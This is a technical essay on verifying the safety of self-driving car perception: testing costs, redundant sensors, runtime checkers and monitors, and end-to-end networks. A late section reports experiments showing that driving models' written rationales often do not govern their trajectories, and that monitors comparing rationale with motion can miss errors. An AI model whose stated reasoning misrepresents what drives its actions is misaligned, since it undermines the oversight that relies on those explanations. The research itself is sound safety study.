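Less severe crashes are more frequent, so the fleet's record provides much more evidence about them. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The published figures imply about three such crashes where people would have had 58. Even allowing for the small count, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about a seventh of the human benchmark. At 30 mph, that limit is less than one such crash per million hours. The count includes crashes caused by misperception, so the same limit applies to them.

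TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than the average driver where they operate, but not that they would be safer elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways. The figures also don't separate perception errors from other causes of crashes. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. Braking for phantom objects would cause more rear-end crashes, but so would inattentive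 drivers behind the car, and the published counts don't separate the two.

### When the software changes

Waymo's cars drove those miles with a series of software releases. The company says its crash statistics don't establish that a system is safe enough. It judges that for each release, using its safety case.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of planning code means driving the 30 billion miles again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure. They consider perception easier to test, since developers can record sensor data once, establish the ground truth, and run every new version on the same recordings. Recordings don't work for testing a planner, because they don't show how other drivers would have reacted to the new planner.

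A simulator can supply human drivers' reactions, but then someone has to validate the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example in which a simulator predicts the crash rate of one planner almost perfectly. Once every 10⁸ hours, a new planner does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model their confusion, because the old planner never provoked it.

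The same argument counts against their own plan for perception, because perception errors also depend on how the car drives. They would test perception on recordings of human drivers, assuming that any reasonable planner has only a minor effect on what the sensors detect and that developers can correct for this effect by modifying the data. But at a target of 10⁻⁹, even a position that the car takes very rarely can matter.

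Recordings also need labels. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated the cost of showing directly that perception is much safer than a human driver, using one camera frame for every ten metres. Under their most favourable assumptions, this would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Software can label frames far more cheaply than people, but if it makes the same mistakes as the car's perception, comparing the two won't reveal them. Werling and colleagues recommend restricting access to the test recordings to keep developers from tuning their software to them.

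### Dividing the test among three sensors

To reduce the amount of testing needed, the RSS paper proposes three redundant subsystems that use different technologies, such as camera, radar and lidar. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. Braking whenever any one of them reports danger would make missed dangers even rarer, but the car would also brake for every false alarm from any subsystem.

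The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Suppose each subsystem misses one with probability at most p, and any two miss it together with probability at most cp². Independent subsystems have c = 1. There are three possible pairs, so the majority's miss probability is at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to phantoms, which gives a total of

P(dangerous mistake) ≤ 6cp²

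With c = 1 and a target of 10⁻⁹, each subsystem can have a failure probability of at most about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 230,000 hours of testing without a failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the requirement at "order of" 10⁵ hours, which is 10,000 times less than a direct test would need. At Gottschalk and colleagues' lowest price, labelling 10⁵ hours of driving would cost roughly €370 million, which a large carmaker could conceivably pay.

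All of this saving depends on c. Take two channels that each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ an hour, and suppose that some share of each channel's failures comes from a common cause that disables both:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that both channels fail in an hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.01% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 25% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

With a 1% share, a double failure is a thousand times more likely than if the failures were independent, so c is about 1,000. Adding a more reliable sensor hardly helps if the common cause disables it too. Salay and colleagues' stopped-car argument had the same weakness, because successive frames, like separate sensors, can fail from a common cause.

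Engineers could try to measure the common share. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.01%, they would need to observe about 30,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared by the other. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take about three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that proving the correlation between two channels is low enough takes about as much data as the direct test it was meant to replace.

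### Do different channels fail together?

The claim that sensors' errors are independent therefore has to rest on engineering arguments. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar works in bad weather but metal objects can confuse it, while cameras have the opposite strengths. They expect fog to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there, so the two would rarely make the same mistake.

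The physics supports this, but the channels also contain software. Werling and colleagues give the example of stationary objects, which both radar and lidar software sometimes fail to separate from the background. If both miss a stopped car, a majority vote overrules the camera that detected it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes further faults that arise between the sensors and the software that combines their data. Frames can freeze or arrive late, and a calibration error can shift the position of everything a sensor reports while the sensor still appears to work normally.

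Gottschalk and colleagues measured how often separately trained neural networks make errors on the same images. They used small networks and standard collections of handwritten letters and of photographs of animals and machines. The correlation between two networks' errors was between 0.57 and 0.74. Changing the network's design or its starting values made almost no difference, and training on different images reduced the correlation only somewhat. Networks in the least correlated pairs misread about 10% of the letters, but when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 62% of the time, far more often than if their errors were independent.

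The two networks' errors coincided almost completely on the images where both were most confident. Some of those images may have been mislabeled. If the labels were correct, comparing the networks' outputs would not reveal these errors, and neither would their confidence scores.

Giving each network a different view of the same object worked better. When the networks saw three-dimensional digits from different angles, the correlation between their errors fell to about 0.25. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalising shared errors during training. A strong penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3 but reduced average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

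For rare failures, the correlation between two channels' failures is roughly the share of one channel's failures that also occur in the other. A correlation of 0.25 would therefore reduce the testing requirement only about fourfold. Even a correlation of 0.01 would reduce it only a hundredfold, but if the failures were independent, the reduction would be a factor of tens of thousands.

These numbers don't carry over directly to a car, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge. A camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit, and networks that fail one time in ten may not behave like channels that fail once in 100,000 hours. The argument depends on how often a car's camera, lidar and radar miss the same object on the road, and none of these works measures that. The experiments do show that training networks separately is not enough to justify assuming that they fail independently.

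### BMW's estimate of the remaining risk

The framework behind BMW's traffic-jam system also relies on a two-out-of-three vote, but it tries to model what the channels have in common. Werling and colleagues begin with the independent case. In 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian, three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. They estimate each miss probability as

(misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

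which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The formula comes from treating every miss probability as equally likely before the test, and it keeps a sensor with a clean record from getting an estimate of zero. Adding up the three pairs gives a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ that the vote fails. Testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

Most of that hundredfold saving comes from the assumption. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in the 1,000 encounters, that result alone would show only that double misses occur in at most 0.3% of encounters, a limit 270 times the estimate.

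The framework therefore looks for conditions that affect several channels. Suppose each of three channels misses 0.2% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the vote fails in about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters. Now suppose all the misses happen in the one encounter in ten with heavy spray, where each channel independently misses 2%. The vote then fails in about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, ten times as many, even though each channel still misses 0.2% overall. A Bayesian network can represent how a shared condition such as spray affects several channels. It is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a probability model for each variable.

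To find the relevant conditions, engineers vary several at once on a test track. Werling and colleagues illustrate why with artificial data for four conditions, including the car's speed and the angle of the obstacle. Changing one condition at a time over 100 runs did not show that the angle mattered. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values in 96 runs did, because the angle had a different effect at high speed. They advise keeping even a condition with a weak effect in the model if it affects more than one channel.

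Engineers then simulate many encounters drawn from the model. In the example of a vehicle partly blocking the lane, the rate of more serious injuries across 100,000 simulated encounters was about ten times the total budget for all scenarios. Speed was the main cause, because in faster encounters all three channels tended to detect the obstacle later and the car needed more room to stop. To reduce the risk, the designers limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane.

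This is much better than multiplying three miss rates, because a reviewer can inspect and dispute each link in the model. But it assumes that engineers have found all the important shared conditions, and that the channels fail independently once those are accounted for. Werling and colleagues concede that the strength of a dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures. They also want the manufacturer to monitor customers' cars and shut the system down on stretches of road where incidents cluster.

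### Counting evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods can also combine earlier evidence with test results. For failures over time, Werling and colleagues estimate the rate as (failures + 1) / hours, so 2,000 failure-free hours of lane keeping give an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour. A developer with good reasons to expect a low rate could count those reasons as extra failure-free hours. But for a failure-free test of 10⁵ hours to give an estimate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the earlier evidence would have to count as almost a billion hours, and the test would contribute only 0.01% of the total.

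A more cautious calculation assumes only that engineers are 90% sure before the test that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ an hour. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. That is 25 times lower than the test alone would give, but 400 times higher than the 10⁻⁹ target. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief is on a rate of about one failure in 100,000 hours, and a car with that rate has a 37% chance of passing the test.

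The developer must justify the 90% separately. The driving record of an earlier release could support it, but the developer would then have to show that the update had not introduced a new way to fail.

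## Can a car be safer than the perception it relies on?

If testing can't show that dangerous misperceptions are rare enough, developers can still try to build a car that tolerates them. Fränzle and Hein look for that tolerance in the car's decisions. Before the car pulls out around an obstacle, its software evaluates a guard, a logical condition that must hold for the manoeuvre to begin. In their example, perception divides the road into a grid and labels each occupied cell with a type of object. The guard requires an obstacle in the car's own lane and, in the oncoming lane, no pedestrians within the next 20 cells, no cars within 40 and no motorcycles within 60.

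A single wrong cell often makes no difference. Suppose an oncoming car fills five cells, and perception has a two-in-three chance of detecting it in each. The guard wrongly reports a clear lane only if perception misses the car in all five cells. If the errors are independent, this happens one time in 243. But if the same glare hides the whole car, it can happen up to one time in three.

Requiring every cell to be empty also means the car will sometimes wait when the lane is clear. If the guard covers 100 empty cells and perception wrongly marks each as occupied 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the car will wait unnecessarily in 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, of cases.

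### Guards that agree on the truth

Fränzle and Hein rewrite a guard so that its result stays the same when perception is correct but can change when perception is wrong. For example, if every car fills at least five cells, the true number of occupied cells is never between one and four. The conditions "no cell is occupied" and "fewer than two cells are occupied" are therefore equivalent when perception is correct.

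With the error rates above, the second version blocks a clear lane only about 0.5% of the time. But it misses an oncoming car that perception detects in just one of the car's five cells. Ignoring false detections elsewhere, this raises the rate of missed cars from 1 in 243 to 11 in 243, or 4.5%.

The paper's own example is a guard for steering around a flat obstacle that covers exactly six of the 15 cells in front of the car. Perception detects the obstacle in 85% of the cells it covers and falsely fills 20% of the others, with independent errors. The guard can require anything from one to six occupied cells without changing its meaning:

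| Occupied cells required | Reports an obstacle on an empty road | Misses a real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 0.0002% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 4.6% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 16.6% |

A false report would make the car swerve needlessly, and a car that misses an obstacle in its own lane may drive into it, so both kinds of error matter here. Fränzle and Hein treat only false reports as dangerous and count missed obstacles as a loss of performance. By that measure, requiring six cells instead of one makes the guard 16 times safer. But no threshold brings both error rates below 16%, which is hardly better than a single cell.

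Fränzle and Hein expect much better results from finer grids. If each cell were split into four and the errors stayed independent, a threshold of 20 occupied cells out of 60 would give about 1% false reports and 0.3% misses. But the four small cells would come from the same patch of the same image, so their errors would probably occur together. Fränzle and Hein expect such dependence between neighbouring cells and leave it to future work.

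They also describe how a computer could choose the best version of a guard. Some combinations of cells never occur in a true scene, so the guard's answer to them affects only how it reacts to errors and can be chosen freely. An integer program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, sets each of these answers to yes or no so that the car may act as often as possible when it should, while wrong activations stay below a chosen limit. Sometimes no version meets the limit. The number of combinations doubles with every cell, so the direct method becomes impractical much beyond 20 cells. Grouping cells that behave alike shortens the calculation, but the code for this was unfinished when the paper appeared.

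The rewriting depends on facts about the scene, such as the minimum number of cells a car fills, and those facts must hold for what the sensors can detect. If a lorry hides most of an oncoming car, the sensors may detect only one of its cells, and a guard that requires two will miss the car.

### Correcting perception on the road

Engineers can also correct the observations before the controller uses them, rather than change how the car combines them. A perception contract starts from the true state, which a car on the road doesn't know, so an inverse perception contract starts from perception's output and gives a set of true states that could have produced it.

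Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small neural network to produce such sets for a drone that used its camera to locate a landing pad. Training penalised sets that left out the pad's true position. It also penalised large sets, because a set containing every position would always include the true one but be useless.

The drone had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 centimetres wide and 5 centimetres high at the pad. If the set was small enough to fit in a box that size, the drone landed. Otherwise it flew to the near edge of the set and measured again. It landed safely in all ten runs, while a version that relied on its first measurement succeeded in only one of ten.

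Most of the perception error came from a lag between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the drone. With the same lag as in training, the true position fell outside the network's set in 0.19% of measurements. (That figure can't be exact, because a single failure in a test of about 300 measurements is already 0.33%.) A longer lag raised the failure rate to 11%. The lag was not one of the network's inputs, so the network couldn't enlarge its sets to compensate.

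Sun and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the failure rate for new data of the same kind. The limit includes a term that grows with the number of network parameters per training sample. With roughly 10,000 parameters and 5,000 samples, the limit is probably too loose to be useful. The drone had two further advantages over a car: an external system supplied its position, and the drone could hover while it took another measurement.

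### Fifty-four scenarios

Miao and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated car that stays in its lane and follows another vehicle. They collected 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of driving. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Running the network repeatedly on one perception output gives a range of possible true states.

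The software then picks the riskiest of these states, the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane, and passes it to the unchanged controller. If perception reports a gap of 38 metres in fog and the possible gaps run from 29 to 41, the controller acts as if the gap were 29.

Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe if three conditions hold: the car would be safe with perfect perception, the set always contains the true state, and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The last condition is plausible for the gap ahead, because braking hard enough for a gap of 29 metres is also enough for one of 41. It is harder to meet for steering. If the car may be either left or right of the lane's centre, a correction that is safe on one side can take it out of the lane on the other. They chose the weights in their measure of risk by trial and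 error.

The tests covered every combination of three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. The car completed all 54 safely when given true observations, but when it relied on learned perception, it safely completed only the nine in clear weather. With the correction, it also safely completed 33 of the 45 scenarios with fog and rain, and the correction did no harm in clear weather. Runs in those 33 scenarios took 2.8% longer on average than runs with true observations, so the car did not achieve safety simply by driving very slowly.

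In the remaining 12 scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the inferred set. If the true gap is 25 metres and the set starts at 29, even the most cautious choice overestimates the gap, and the proof no longer applies.

That explanation is probably incomplete. On test data, the set left out the true state in 8.8% of cases, so it must have done so at times in many of the successful runs too. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception and correction. The controller's steering method therefore seems to affect whether a car recovers from a bad correction.

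The method also works only when there is a reported distance to correct. In one of the paper's bad-weather images, the detector misses the vehicle ahead entirely.

### A simple detector that can apply the brakes

A second detector can catch objects the first one misses if the two don't fail in the same way. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, pioneered by the computer scientist Lui Sha, which pairs a capable controller that nobody can verify with a simple one that engineers can analyse. A monitor switches to the simple controller when the system nears danger. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the simple controller typically halts the system, uses classical control techniques to keep it safe, or does both.

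*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a successor to a design called Synergistic Redundancy, applies this to obstacle detection. Baidu's Apollo software drives the car, while a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering checks the lidar data for obstacles that Apollo has missed. In each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest laser beam, which it assumes hits the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope between each point and the next. On a level road the slope stays close to zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats the point and everything above it as an obstacle.

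Engineers know the angles of the beams, so they can calculate how tall an object must be at each distance to guarantee that the algorithm detects it. The algorithm doesn't classify anything, so the changing labels in Tempe would not have affected it. The checker brakes if the car could hit a missed obstacle within the time it needs to stop.

The range at which detection is certain sets a speed limit:

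v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the braking rate, L the computing delay and D the distance available for stopping. For an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, a braking rate of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, Bansal and colleagues calculate a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). This implies a D of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres.

The limit was tested in a simulator by deleting the obstacle from the learned system's output. At speeds below the limit, the car did as well as one that braked fully from the start of the run, but above the limit it had more collisions than that car.

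The checker took 7 milliseconds on average to find obstacles and 38 at worst, plus up to 10 to decide whether to brake. The learned system's segmentation step alone averaged 69 milliseconds. The checker's worst total, 48 milliseconds, is almost five times the delay used in the speed calculation, but using 48 milliseconds instead would lower the limit only to about 17.4 m/s. The measured times don't include any wait for the next lidar scan.

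The team also ran the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison accepted 7,402. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two, which left no missed obstacles. This would put the miss rate below 0.04% with 95% confidence if the cases were independent, but many were the same vehicle in successive frames, so the evidence is weaker. The test did not measure false alarms.

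### What the checker needs from its lidar

The guarantee assumes that every beam hitting a solid object within range returns a usable signal. Rain, smoke and fog can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. The algorithm also needs a point on the road in front of the obstacle. In the Waymo data, this ruled out obstacles closer than about 6.7 metres, and the researchers suggest covering that area with extra sensors mounted lower.

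According to the paper, haze typically cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. With the simulated lidar, the safe speed would fall to about 12 m/s in haze and 3.6 m/s in dense fog. The car therefore has to recognise the fog and estimate how far its lidar can still reach, which Bansal and colleagues leave to other methods.

The checker can therefore compensate for software that misreads good data, but not for data that contain too little information. Apollo also relies on lidar, so a lidar fault can disable both Apollo and the checker. The proof covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The pedestrian in Tempe was walking across the road, so although the checker might well have braked, the guarantee would not have applied to her.

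### Fewer needless stops

A checker that can't determine which lane an obstacle is in will sometimes stop the car for one that isn't in its way. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened. They recorded a learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the driver had missed it. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car with the original checker finished only one route in ten.

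They then let the checker use the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. The new version brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. It finished seven out of ten routes, taking about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned driver alone. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned driver crashed in all ten runs, while both checkers stopped the car every time.

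Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane estimate does no harm if only the obstacle detector fails. Their formulas also cover the case where both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes a failure by itself, f₂ the probability that an unchecked missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the checker. The failure probability is f₁ with the original checker and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with the new one. If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 1 and f₃ is 0.5, the new checker raises the failure probability from 10% to 55%.

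They regard such double failures as outside either design's guarantee, because a car that can't find its lane is in danger anyway. That is reasonable for a car that has lost its lane completely, but a brief lane error could be harmless on its own and fatal if it makes a stopped car appear to be in the next lane just when the obstacle detector misses it.

The proof treats lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. In the experiment, however, both came from the same learned model and sensor data, so glare could disturb both at once. This common-cause problem also limits redundant sensors.

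### Monitors for disagreement and novelty

Monitors can also check for signs that perception has become unreliable, without working out what is there. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) installed two such monitors in a Volkswagen ID.3. A function monitor compares the objects found by a camera-based network with those found by a lidar-based one. It raises an alarm if the two sets differ too much within a zone around the car that depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. An anomaly monitor, itself a neural network, checks for camera images unlike those in the training data.

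The researchers tested each monitor with a staged scene in a car park. To test the function monitor, they put a box with a picture of a car on it in the road. The camera network labelled the box a truck, the lidar network found no vehicle, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop. To test the anomaly monitor, they had a person lie in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and stopped the car. After the researchers retrained the perception network on the recording, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm.

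Two scenes show that the monitors can work, but not how reliably. Aslam and colleagues call the evaluation qualitative and give no detection rates, false-alarm rates or reaction times. The network was also trained on a recording of the same staged scene, so its recognition of the person there is weak evidence that it would recognise other people lying on other roads.

Both monitors also depend on sensing. With only two networks, the function monitor can detect a disagreement but can't determine which network is right, and if both miss the same object, it detects no disagreement. The anomaly monitor used only the front camera, so it had no information about anything that camera couldn't capture.

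The full design would switch to a simpler detector without learned components, but the team has not yet tested the switch. That detector looks for rectangles the size of vehicles and cylinders the size of pedestrians, so a person lying in the road may not match either shape.

### When braking is not enough

Most of these checks respond to trouble by braking, which can cause a crash. Suppose a monitor checks ten frames a second and raises a false alarm in one frame in a million. The car would then make an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours. If one such stop in 10,000 injures someone, perhaps because the driver behind reacts too late, the monitor would cause an injury about every 280,000 hours. With a false alarm in one frame in 10,000, it would cause one about every 2,800 hours. Human drivers have an injury accident about one-seventh as often, once every 20,000 hours.

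Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this problem using the example of a deer jumping in front of a car. If the learned system misses the deer, the checker brakes. Once the learned system detects the deer, the checker gives up control, even if the car then hits it. Swerving or stopping might cause a worse crash with another vehicle, and the checker cannot compare the two crashes.

Instead of braking immediately, the checker in Synergistic Simplex can send the planner the position of a missed obstacle and request a new plan. It brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. In a separate simulation, the car finished 29 of 39 routes this way, because the planner sometimes changed lanes before the checker had to brake. On a busy road, the next lane would also have to be free of moving traffic, which the checker's guarantee doesn't cover.

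Staying stopped isn't always right either. The Cruise robotaxi that had a woman underneath it should have stayed where it was, but a car that stops on a railway crossing needs to move. A car has to rely on perception to tell these situations apart.

Even an ordinary stop requires some perception. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 7.5 seconds and 112 metres to stop. If the road bends, the car has to keep finding its lane throughout that distance.

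## What can be checked when perception and planning are one learned network?

Perception contracts, corrected observations and truth substitution all work on the description of the scene that perception passes to the planner. An end-to-end driving system may have no such description. One neural network takes in sensor data and produces either steering and acceleration commands or a trajectory, the path and speed the car should follow for the next few seconds. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that training adjusts the entire network at once, from the commands back to the sensor inputs.

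A modular car's command is g(h(x, e)), where x is the true state, e is the environment, h is perception and g is the planner. An end-to-end car replaces g and h with a single function, so its command is π(x, e).

Many of these networks also produce output that people can read, such as a list of objects, an occupancy map showing which parts of the surrounding space are filled, or a written rationale ("slow down for the pedestrian"). Models that combine images, text and driving are called vision-language-action models.

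### Which cars work this way

Tesla is the clearest case of perception and planning being one learned network. In *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the network driving its cars no longer does "explicit perception" of vehicles or road boundaries. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) puts Wayve and Waabi in the same group. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, accepts that description "at a very simple level" in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He adds that more data won't reliably remove the network's errors, so the architecture has to provide safety.

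Waymo also trains its model end to end, but keeps some structure. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model's parts exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers without a fixed human meaning. The model also outputs objects and road layout, and a separate onboard layer verifies each trajectory. Agarwal's *Compound AI* (2026) describes a similar design at General Motors. Torc's *AV 3.0* says the trucking company keeps modules for perception, prediction and planning but trains them together.

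NVIDIA pairs an end-to-end model with a safety-certified perception and planning stack. Mobileye stays closest to the modular design. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate components for sensing, planning and acting, with RSS as a fixed set of rules. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and each company recommends the design it sells.

### The case against the interface

Elluswamy argues that the interface between perception and planning is badly defined and can lose critical information, because passing uncertainty through the whole system is hard. Suppose the perception system estimates a 40% chance that a shape behind a parked van is a child. If the object list includes only detections above 50%, it leaves out the shape, so the planner won't slow down for it. He also thinks engineers can't write down every trade-off, such as when to cross into an empty oncoming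 lane to avoid a puddle.

The Tempe crash supports part of this argument. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's past positions whenever her label changed, an error that came from the object descriptions passed between modules. But investigators could find it because the software had recorded each label and predicted path. With an end-to-end network, they would have had the sensor data and the commands, but might not have been able to tell whether the network had failed to detect her or had detected her and driven on.

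Agarwal makes the same point about development. Engineers can test modules separately and trace a failure to one of them, while a pure end-to-end system has no clear component boundaries. He concedes that modular systems adapt less well to new places and rare situations. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says a large collection of specialised modules can't be maintained at scale, but it also rejects a single "black box". Aurora, which wants explicit driving rules, expects that systems sold as end-to-end won't be end-to-end in practice.

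### What engineers lose without it

Counterfactual safety has no definite meaning for the function π, because π has no object list to which engineers could add a missed pedestrian. The function also has no perception output to which a perception contract could apply.

Developers could instead write a contract for the trajectory that specifies a set of safe trajectories for each true state. The proof would then be almost trivial, because every trajectory in the set is safe by definition. The safety argument would depend almost entirely on testing whether the network's trajectories stay within the set.

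Requirements on the whole car, such as BMW's illustrative limit of one failure to react in two million encounters with a partly blocked lane, apply to any design. But in an end-to-end car, engineers can't turn that limit into a miss rate for a detector. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the car meets the limit, they would need about six million encounters without a failure, which is 300 million hours of ordinary driving at one encounter every 50 hours. Developers of a modular system can try to show this with less driving, but only by making assumptions about how the detector's misses cluster.

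In hybrids such as GM's, truth substitution only partly works. The component that generates trajectories receives both a list of tracked objects and embeddings. If engineers add a missed pedestrian to the list, the embeddings still come from an encoder that may have overlooked her. The contradictory inputs may be unlike anything in training, so engineers may learn little about how the car would drive with correct perception.

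### Does the trajectory depend on the readable output?

Suppose a network condenses its images into internal features z. One branch turns z into an object list, A(z), and another turns it into a trajectory, B(z). The list may correctly include a pedestrian while the car drives at her, because B does not take the list as input. Elluswamy says that Tesla's network can output objects, occupancy and explanations, which help with debugging, but that only the control actions matter in the car.

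The rationale a driving model writes may not influence the trajectory it plans. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that some models generate the text and the trajectory in parallel because writing the text first is too slow for real-time driving. Even when the text comes first, the trajectory may not depend on it.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's rationale affects its trajectory in four models, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited each model's rationale, kept the images the same and had the model generate a new trajectory. They then subtracted the change caused by a harmless paraphrase from the change caused by the edit. They also blanked the cameras for comparison, and checked whether unedited trajectories ended on the side the rationale had named.

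| Model | Shift when the rationale is deleted | Shift when its decision is rewritten | Shift when cameras are blanked | Trajectory ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |
| ORION (on a different dataset) | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |

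The side named in AutoVLA's rationale was usually correct, but reversing the decision stated in the rationale changed the trajectory less than deleting the rationale did. A rationale can therefore describe a trajectory accurately without determining it, presumably because the images influence both. An engineer who compared only the rationale with the car's motion would wrongly conclude that the rationale caused the motion.

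NVIDIA's Alpamayo models responded more to the content, yet their stated direction predicted which side the car ended up on no better than chance. That comparison may be unfair, because their rationales often describe a small nudge within the lane, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up on the right. The average shifts are also hard to judge because they mix changes that should have effects of different sizes. Changing "nudge left" to "nudge right" should move a trajectory by a metre or two, but changing "stop" to "keep going" should move its end much further.

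Manalu and colleagues also edited the camera images to remove the object named as the reason for a model's decision, such as a stopped truck. The new rationales no longer mentioned the object, but the new trajectories didn't always match them. In one case, the stated decision changed from nudging right to nudging left while the trajectory stayed almost the same.

Other experiments on Alpamayo-R1 differ on how closely changes in the rationale match changes in the car's actions. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, cite one in which small changes to the images altered the car's actions, in some cases causing collisions, while the rationale stayed the same. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites another, in which disturbing the sensor data moved trajectories 5.3 times as far when the rationale changed as when it didn't. This makes a changed rationale a useful warning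 sign, but it doesn't show that the rationale controls the car, since a stronger disturbance could change both the rationale and the trajectory.

All of these experiments concern text. An object list or occupancy map would need its own test, and editing an object list can't change the trajectory if the trajectory branch doesn't read the list.

Researchers are also trying to train models so that their rationales are connected to their trajectories. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) rewards a model when its rationale makes it more confident in its own trajectory. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training rationales from the internal record of a rule-based planner, so they reflect what determined that planner's motion. The network trained on them may still arrive at its trajectory in another way. *Drive the Thoughts* instead compares text and trajectory while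 the car drives. Such a monitor can catch a contradiction, but if the network misses a pedestrian, the text and trajectory may both keep the car at the same speed, and the monitor would not detect the error.

### Checking the trajectory against another description

A developer can check the network's proposed trajectory against a separately perceived scene without changing the network. Jain and colleagues did this with Drive-JEPA, an end-to-end planner that proposes 32 paths and picks the one it scores highest. A separate vision-language model listed facts such as the colour of the traffic light and the free distance ahead. A rule-based program then removed every path that conflicted with these facts.

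On a set of difficult scenes, the check raised the planner's driving score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. Some of that gain might have come from changing the path at all, so the researchers also ran a control that switched to the next-best path in the same frames without consulting any facts. The check beat the control by 2.0 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.1 to 4.2. When the check used exact facts from maps and annotations, the margin was 3.6 points and the interval excluded zero.

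Giving the checker exact facts makes truth substitution possible again, but only for the checker. The results show how much the checker could help if its own perception were right, but give no information about what the planner perceives.

The real checker was often wrong. It changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed its reason in only 40% of them. In real images, its model missed about a third of red lights, and the checker does not intervene when its model misses a fact. Adding a limit based on free distance to a stronger version of the planner lowered the score on ordinary scenes from 90.2 to 88.2, partly because the limit shortened safe paths. The clear benefit is that a reviewer can trace each intervention to a stated fact and check whether it was true.

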